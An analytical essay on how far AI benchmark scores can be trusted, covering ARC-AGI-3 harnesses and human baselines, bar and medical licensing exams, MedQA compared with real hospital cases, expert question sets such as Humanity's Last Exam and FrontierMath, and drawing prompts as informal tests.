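ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only games in which at least two people had completed every level. It tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco, who each had one attempt and earned $5 for completing it. A game that only one person in ten can solve would still qualify about 26% of the time.

Few of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3 were easy for people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at them. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

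The human baseline is also more demanding than the median person's performance, because ARC Prize takes the median number of actions only among people who finished the level. It originally used the second-best player's action count, but changed this because a lucky early choice in one game could set a baseline that good play couldn't match. The change, together with a higher cap on each level's score, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

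A model that scores 100% is thus well ahead of the average tester, while one that scores 40% may be only slightly behind. In March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%, it was fair to say that people solved everything and machines almost nothing, but this claim exaggerated how much a model would have to improve to match an ordinary player.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
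|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July or August | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are all from the semi-private set of 55 games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. The Provider Adapter is a second harness that ARC Prize introduced with Astra.

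Sol's score of 7.8% was the strangest. Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades, so one would expect it to manage a children's puzzle game. The conjecture is that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness. After every action, the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Without its earlier plans and guesses, Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each.

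OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and it had the model summarize older material when the text grew too long, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. These are OpenAI's results for its own model, but ARC Prize later built the same two features into the Provider Adapter and found large gains for other companies' models too.

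The harness explains only part of Sol's low score. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below 48%, OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. That is worse than most people would expect of a system that can prove a famous conjecture. *ARC-AGI-3* had already proposed an explanation: reasoning models do well when their training covers the subject and a program can check the answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The games give a clear signal when a level ends but very little feedback before then, and their designers tried to make prior knowledge useless.

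Sol's other results support this explanation. It had completed Pokémon FireRed, and it beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. Both games have words, familiar symbols and goals that a player can read about, so Sol could draw on what it knew about games. The ARC games lack these, and Sol was weak at learning without them.

GPT-6 Astra largely overcame this weakness two months later. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. The second run was cheaper because the model needed fewer actions and didn't have to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 96% figure presumably comes from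 the Provider Adapter run, since a model that beat the human baseline on nearly every level would score far more than 62.7%.

In its notes, Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had similarly turned some games into algebra. The test's designers wanted to measure this kind of rule-finding, so the notes are better evidence of validity than the score alone. A model that was guessing or repeating memorized moves wouldn't need to write rules and revise them.

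### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes older material. Neither gives the model extra tools or advice about the games. A custom harness can include almost anything, such as code that stores every grid, a program that simulates the game, or a second model that checks the first one's ideas.

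TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% score belongs to the model and harness together. It points out that many people, TNW included, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, though the two came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none, so the choice of harness mattered more than how long the model thought.

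ARC Prize had a similar reason for its original rule. According to The Decoder, it replied to OpenAI that standard settings without company-specific features keep comparisons fair. The foundation had also seen a custom harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one public game. In another game, which the harness's builders hadn't seen, the model scored 0% with or without it, so much of the first result reflects the builders' ingenuity.

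But that argument doesn't apply to memory. Human testers remember what they were thinking on the previous move, and nobody would attribute their scores to a person plus a harness. Developers also train their models to use retained reasoning, and ordinary products provide it. A model without it loses its reasoning after each move and has to rely on its notes, so the test mostly measures how good those notes are.

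Chollet has accepted a version of this distinction. According to the technology blog Noqta, he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. That seems right, because the test should exclude harnesses that contain knowledge about the task, and a setting that preserves a model's reasoning contains none. The 99.9% is then a fair measure of what Astra can do in an unfamiliar game.

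The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, though those conditions may favor some models. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the Provider Adapter. Fable may write better notes, or there may be no real difference, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. With 55 games, the sampling margin on a score of 70% could be as large as 12 points, which is far too small to explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

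### Perfect scores on the public games

At least a month before Astra's release, several teams had reached about 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only on the 25 public games. NVIDIA later reported a score of 100% on the same games for AVO, an agent system that its researchers first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO has a memory that lasts beyond a single conversation and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. Using Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. ARC Prize reports a score of about 30% for Opus 5 in the standard harness.

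NVIDIA warns that the two runs differed in more than the harness, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure AVO's contribution. It also says it has no result on the semi-private or fully private games. Its main claim is that an agent system can carry over from one kind of work to another. The memory and supervisor did carry over, but NVIDIA also borrowed parts of the game interface from VISTA, an earlier harness for ARC-AGI-3, so AVO had some preparation for the test.

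The public games are a weaker test because anyone can play them, and builders can adjust a harness until it works. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. Some teams also gave themselves extra chances. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a different model to rerun every game on which their system had scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

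It isn't clear whether the public games are easier or harder than the others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper from April describes them as significantly easier than the private games, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3% against 7.8%), which fits the earlier description, but one model's results can't settle the question. Until ARC Prize explains the change, public scores can't be reliably converted into semi-private ones.

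The contest tests custom systems more strictly, since entrants never see the games that decide it. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% for Tufa Labs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. Frieder found that no single component explained the result. A well-designed system can therefore score well on unseen games with a model much weaker than Astra, so we can infer little about the model from the system's score.

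### What the low scores showed

In April 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on the test, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and major innovation as "well outside our reach". When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence) did not yet exist and called the dataset "the receipt", meaning the proof. By September, a model had matched the human baseline.

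The low scores reflected a real weakness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two models that were already excellent at programming. The standard harness alone can't explain scores that low, because Astra later scored 62.7% with it. The two models' high programming scores did not mean that they could learn an unfamiliar game.

Low early scores on the ARC-AGI tests were poor evidence of how long models would remain weak at them. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but a little over a year at most on each of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. A score near zero on a new test is especially hard to interpret, because a model close to succeeding can score as low as one that is far from it. In ARC-AGI-3, later levels depend on what a player learned in earlier ones, and inefficient play earns almost no points, so a moderate improvement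 in ability can produce a sudden jump in the score.

A failure on the ARC-AGI games also wouldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence in the human sense. People failed more than half of their attempts at the public games, and we don't conclude that those people lack general intelligence. A pattern of failures on tasks that nearly everyone can do would be stronger evidence, but only some of the games are that easy for people.

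### What the high scores show

Astra's result is good evidence that it can work out the rules and goal of a small, unfamiliar world and plan about as efficiently as a capable person, because the games were hidden, the designers had tried to make them unlike the public ones, and ARC Prize ran the test. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Kamradt praised both how efficiently the model learns and how well it plays.

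The ARC-AGI-3 score is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because his formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, while the score counts only actions within the game. A model could have practiced on a million similar games during training, and its score would not be adjusted for that. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but can't inspect a company's training data. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on such games. The hidden games' unfamiliar mechanics make overfitting a less likely explanation for its score than it was for scores on the grid puzzles, but they don't rule it out.

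Measuring efficiency by cost would also give a different picture. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 for a session in which they tried nine games on average, plus $5 for each success, or less than $20 a game. Astra learned in fewer actions than the typical successful player but cost roughly 20 times as much per game. The gap will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper.

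TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It made up fewer answers on a knowledge test and did better at long professional tasks, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general capability, we might have expected Astra to improve on these tests too. ARC-AGI-3 apparently measures something that the index mostly misses, so it is useful alongside other tests but a poor substitute for them.

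The same is true of the different versions of ARC-AGI. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%, respectively. The harness may have held both models back on the games, but the drops are large enough to show that success on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success in an interactive setting. We should be equally cautious about inferring from ARC-AGI-3 that a model can learn to run a laboratory or manage a building site, where it may take months to find out whether an action was a mistake.

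### The remaining gap and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the tests measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard. TNW reports that when Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for such a claim was lacking. OpenAI, by contrast, had used the score to announce that the era of AGI had begun.

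On this view, each version of the test is a search for tasks that people can do and machines can't. When models pass, the designers look for a new gap, and general intelligence has been reached when they can no longer find one. ARC Prize (2025) set out this criterion with ARC-AGI-2, before Astra's success. Under it, no score on any existing version could establish AGI. ARC Prize sometimes treated low scores as proof that AGI had not been reached, which is more defensible, because a single clear gap shows that the criterion has not been met.

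Critics doubt that the scores track general intelligence even to that extent. In an article about earlier results on the grid puzzles, The Decoder described the tests as a casualty of relentless optimization. It cited the AI company Poetiq, which had found that many models do significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, a sign of contamination. The speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 would fit Burnham's "contingent" world, in which developers close one specific gap after another, but it also fits a real improvement in learning ability.

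A new test could help distinguish between these explanations. If models have become better at learning in general, they should do fairly well on an unfamiliar kind of task before developers have had time to prepare for it. In March 2026, models that scored well on ARC-AGI-2 failed this check, getting less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas rather than known ones. The foundation calls models' remaining weakness at coming up with new ideas the "invention gap".

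The foundation may find it hard to demonstrate a gap in invention between people and AI. Its organizers credit this year's AI proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, to the same abilities in finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Many mathematicians would say that such proofs also need new ideas. To show the gap exists, ARC-AGI-4 will need tasks on which ordinary people come up with ideas that these models can't.

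## Domain exams and expert question sets

Exams for lawyers and doctors reward the kind of prior knowledge that the designers of the ARC-AGI games tried to make useless. The exams also have authority because of decades of evidence about the people who pass them, and developers rely on some of that authority when they announce that a model has passed. But evidence about people may not hold for models.

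### What a pass implies about a person

Multiple-choice questions cannot test whether a doctor can calm a frightened patient or notice that someone is leaving something out. A hospital can still infer something about these skills from a passing score, because people who pass have usually learned some of their medicine on hospital wards, where they also practiced them.

Much of this assurance comes from the training rather than the exam. Suppose 90% of medical graduates can take a patient's history well, whether or not they pass the exam. A hospital can then be fairly confident that a new doctor who passed can take a history, but the exam result adds nothing to that confidence. A model that passes the exam has not had the years of clinical training.

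People also forget most of what they read, so a candidate who answers hundreds of new questions correctly has probably understood the subject. A model can retain far more text. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the bar exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for a model trained on a huge amount of text.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see no compelling reason to assume that the US medical licensing exam serves the same purpose for language models as it does for people. Examiners refined the exam over decades by observing people, and researchers have compared its scores with doctors' later careers. The link between answering questions and practicing medicine might also hold for models, but researchers have to measure it with models as the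 test-takers.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, published by Illinois Tech, one of whose researchers helped run the test, put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the 10th.

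GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 from multiple choice and 140 from essays. Martínez tried to find out how this score became a percentile. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report didn't explain the figure. An early paper by the researchers who ran the test mentioned only a chart from a recent sitting. The best match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

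February is an easy month in which to look good, because most of the people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and only 284 first-timers. The median score in the February chart was about 264, compared with about 282 in July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
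|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. Whether GPT-4 would pass depends only on the pass mark. For comparing it with working lawyers, the last row is the most relevant, since people who fail don't get a license. The last two rows are approximate because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve, and his abstract gives the 48th percentile rather than the 45th for the whole exam. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion.

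The gap between GPT-4's multiple-choice and essay results may matter more than the dispute over which test-takers to compare it with. Compared with people who passed the exam, GPT-4 did better than most on multiple choice and worse than most on the essays, which are closer to what lawyers do. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays had been graded, so the essay figures are less certain.

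Even a correct percentile may not show how well a model can do a lawyer's work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who objected that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. This alone doesn't make the exam a poor test of models, because it is equally true of human candidates and states still find the exam useful. Their stronger objection is that such exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at". If an exam mostly rewards recall and fluent writing, a model's score will exaggerate its ability at the rest of the job. The most direct research on whether this happens has been in medicine.

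### Medical questions and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, which uses multiple-choice questions from the US licensing exam.

To check MedQA against clinical practice, researchers matched each question to 10 real cases from a large academic hospital. For example, if the answer was a drug, they looked for doctors' notes with that drug in the treatment plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the cases, and calculated how often a model was right about a case when it had answered the matching question correctly.

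The last column in this table is calculated from the other three and isn't in their paper. If every question has the same number of cases, and a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its accuracy on the cases whose question it got wrong is $(r - p\alpha)/(1 - p)$, where $r$ is its accuracy on all the cases and $\alpha$ is its accuracy on the cases whose question it got right.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Cases whose question it got right | Cases whose question it got wrong |
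|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compared the third column with the second, found little improvement, and concluded that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct decision. But the second column includes the cases in the third, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. The last two columns are a better comparison. PMY MedLlama was right about 45% of cases when it had answered the matching question correctly and only about 9% when it hadn't. Four of the seven models show gaps of at least 27 points. So for at least some models, the questions contain information about performance on related cases.

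Domain exams are a poor guide to how well a model will do overall. Every model did worse on the real cases than on MedQA. Even on cases where the model had answered the matching exam question correctly, only Llama 3 got more than half right. Llama 3 also rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the real cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about zero, though seven models are too few to estimate it well. GPT-4 often gave no answer about real notes, which may reflect caution as much as ignorance.

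Part of the drop probably comes from the questions' format. When Alaa and colleagues gave the models more answer options in MedQA, all of them became less accurate. A doctor reading a patient's notes has no list of answers to choose from. The notes also contain many more medical concepts than the exam's short case descriptions, which include only what a candidate needs. Alaa and colleagues' matching method may also account for some of the drop, because two patients who take the same drug can have very different problems.

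Hospitals rarely share patient records, which makes this kind of check hard to repeat. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that the most hospitals had validated.

### When patients use the model themselves

A model that answers medical questions well could still be bad at advising people who don't know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* with 1,298 members of the public. They used ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do about it.

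When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave back misleading or incorrect information. An exam question avoids the first problem because an expert has already picked out the relevant facts, which a doctor would have to draw out of the patient. People usually learn this skill alongside the knowledge an exam tests, but the trial suggests that these models had learned it much less well than they had learned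 medicine.

Poor communication explains only part of the poor results, because the models chose the wrong course of action in more than 40% of cases even when given the full scenario. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Neither the standard benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly the participants would do, and this finding is likely to stay relevant for longer. The failure of simulated patients to predict the results is worrying because they are a common way to make medical tests more realistic.

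### Diagnosis one step at a time

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tests a different part of a doctor's work, deciding what to find out. Its system, MAI-DxO, has to make that decision itself. Most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and initially showed the test-taker only a summary of two or three sentences. At each turn, the test-taker can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the test-taker asks for it specifically, so a request for "blood work" is too vague.

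Early versions of the Gatekeeper replied that a result was unavailable if the published case didn't include it. This revealed that the test-taker was on the wrong track, so the Gatekeeper now invents a plausible result. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's care would be largely the same. Its verdicts agreed well with physicians' verdicts.

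MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks for mistakes. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, recounts one case from the study. The patient kept falling over, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests, and missed the cause. MAI-DxO proposed scurvy because the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit, then confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

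An ordinary exam question would have mentioned the surgery, the diet and perhaps the vitamin C level, and might have listed scurvy as an option. The interactive test can reveal whether a model settles on a diagnosis too early or orders every test available, which would be expensive or dangerous in a hospital.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

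| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

As with the bar exam, the comparison group affects how impressive this result looks. In the 2025 version of the study, the physicians scored about 20% and MAI-DxO up to 85.5%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the physicians couldn't use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The new comparison is fairer because it allows reference materials, but the physicians were still generalists working alone. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, a 2026 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that hospitals usually send patients like these to specialists or teams, which the study didn't include.

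The emergency cases are therefore more informative than the famous ones. They are closer to what general physicians see, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on them. They also partly answer the objection that journal cases are unusual by design, since editors have little reason to publish routine ones.

The harness accounts for only part of these scores. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the journal cases correctly on its own, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With the harness, it got 79.9% right at $2,397 per case, so the main benefit for o3 was cheaper diagnosis. Accuracy rose more with other models, and the average gain was 11 points. IT之家 reports that improvements in the underlying models also explain much of the progress since then.

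The Gatekeeper makes the test fair but also removes the difficulty that participants in the public trial failed to overcome. It answers every question in clinical language, without a real patient's misunderstandings or memory lapses. So the 83% shows that MAI-DxO is good at choosing questions, but not that it could get the answers from a confused or embarrassed patient. Microsoft plans to study this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently. Good results there would show that the assessments were accurate, but researchers would need another study to find out whether patients got better.

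### How experts write questions that are hard enough

The best models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams, so these exams are too easy to show which model is better. Researchers have responded by asking experts to write harder questions. Three of the best-known sets, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, define "hard" in different ways.

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues hired specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same field answered each question and suggested corrections. Then highly educated people from other fields tried each question with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is evidence that the questions require expertise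 and not just good searching. Few benchmarks have been validated this way, but the validation was done with people, so it doesn't show that models need the same expertise to answer.

Many developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Rein and colleagues chose questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had missed. This removes many faulty questions, but the specialists' original answers can't serve as a fair human baseline for the subset, because they are correct by definition and a new specialist might get some questions wrong.

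Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, defined a hard question as one that the models of the time couldn't answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes and received questions from about 1,000 experts in more than 100 subjects. Software first tested each submission on several leading models and rejected it if they did well. Around 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with advanced degrees then cut these down, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

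FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems. Each answer is a number or another object that a program can check, and the problems are designed so that a guess is very unlikely to work. Other mathematicians review each problem for errors and difficulty. Tier 4, the hardest level, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems that might take a specialist weeks to solve. Epoch AI keeps almost all of them private, but OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and solutions.

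### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that experts submit 100 questions, 5 of which have the wrong answer in the key. Models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match the wrong keys. The filter then keeps 19 of the 95 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

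The reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if doing so would take more than about five minutes. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them.

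One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may not be a gas or behave like the other noble gases, and that it hardly counts as part of the Earth.

In a review by the exam's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% in the public set as a whole. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the answer key is wrong, and the two audits used different standards. But even the lower figure is large enough to affect how we read a score. As with the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, a score well above 85% would be a sign that a model had seen the key. In chemistry and biology, a lead of a few points might only show which model makes the same mistakes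 as the question writers.

### Did FrontierMath scores foretell new mathematics?

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Later that month, the Chinese technology reporter henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any model. Epoch AI revised the problem set between the 5% and 97.6% results, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible revision could account for a rise of more than 90 points.

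People had good reasons to doubt that FrontierMath scores would carry over to research. Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, and a model can sometimes find that answer by calculating examples and spotting a pattern, without being able to prove it's correct. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know the answer, or even whether the statement is true, and has to produce a complete proof.

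Models later solved open problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI wrote at Astra's launch that the model had already helped solve long-standing problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November. These results also make leaked answers a poor explanation for the high scores, because the open problems had no known solutions that could have leaked.

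The near-perfect score came too late to predict the first of these proofs. The earlier climb from 5% was more useful, since it correctly suggested that models would soon contribute to research. But almost every score was climbing at the time, so a forecaster might have reached the same conclusion without FrontierMath. Showing that the benchmark predicts research success would require checking whether, among models of about the same age, those with higher scores solve more open problems.

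A newer benchmark, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, makes such a comparison possible. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

This avoids several weaknesses of expert question sets. The benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors, and none of the solutions could have been in the training data of models built before August. A problem could still be translated into Lean incorrectly, which may make it much easier than the original. Low scores will also be hard to interpret. Mathematicians and earlier models had already failed to solve the 68 problems, and some may be too hard for any person or model. A model that solves three of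 them would score about 4% and might still be excellent at mathematics.

### What success in mathematics implies elsewhere

If mathematical ability were a sign of general ability, the best model at mathematics should also be at or near the top in other fields. Astra allows a simple check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its values on Epoch AI's indexes:

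| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

Astra set a record in mathematics but was 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The highest overall value has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 6-point gap between Astra's results in the two fields equals roughly five months of progress, which is a real but small difference. A customer who chose Astra for its mathematics would also have got a model that was very good at software engineering, though not the best available.

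The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 looks larger on the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra 5 points behind. Astra only matched Sol on that index.

Programming is also a favorable comparison, because developers can train models on both code and mathematics using answers that a program can check. A mathematics problem also includes all the facts needed to solve it. Participants in the public medical trial left out facts, and a wrong decision about whether to go to the hospital may not become obvious for days. Astra's mathematics results are a good reason to expect strong results on other problems that are fully stated and easy to check, but much less reason to expect good medical advice, which depends on finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned.

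## Drawing tasks as a test of capability

Simple drawing prompts have become popular informal tests of new language models. The tester types one line, the model replies with code, and the code produces a picture. One reason for their popularity is that almost anyone can see when a drawn bicycle is missing a wheel, while few people can tell whether an answer to a FrontierMath problem is right. It's much less obvious what a good picture implies about the model's other abilities.

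### What a model has to do to draw in code

A model that only produces text can still draw by writing SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. For example, `<circle cx="100" cy="200" r="45"/>` draws a circle with a radius of 45, centered 100 units from the left edge and 200 from the top.

To draw a pelican riding a bicycle in code, a model has to recall the parts, such as the wheels, frame, chain and pedals, and the bird's long bill and pouch. It then has to choose numbers for the position and size of each one. If the wheels are centered at (100, 200) and (260, 200), the pedals belong near (170, 205), and the frame has to link the rear axle, the pedals, the seat and the handlebars. The parts also have to fit together, so if the model raises the seat by 30 units, it has to lengthen the legs or the feet will come off the pedals. Later shapes in the code cover earlier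 ones, so the far leg has to come before the frame and the near leg after it.

People can see a misplaced line as they draw it, but a model that writes all the code for a drawing in one reply has no image to check, so it has to detect overlapping shapes from the numbers alone. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded an example in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026). According to a summary of the model's reasoning, it found that a beak at (484, 84) would overlap the bird's helmet, and made the helmet smaller.

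Some of these demands are harder than others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, tested models on thousands of short drawing prompts and had another model judge the results. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, scored 90.5 out of 100 for coloring objects correctly, 80.2 for arranging them on a flat page, and 74.4 for placing them in front of or behind each other. Depth is probably harder than color because it depends on the order in which the whole program draws its shapes, while a color can be set with one word of code.

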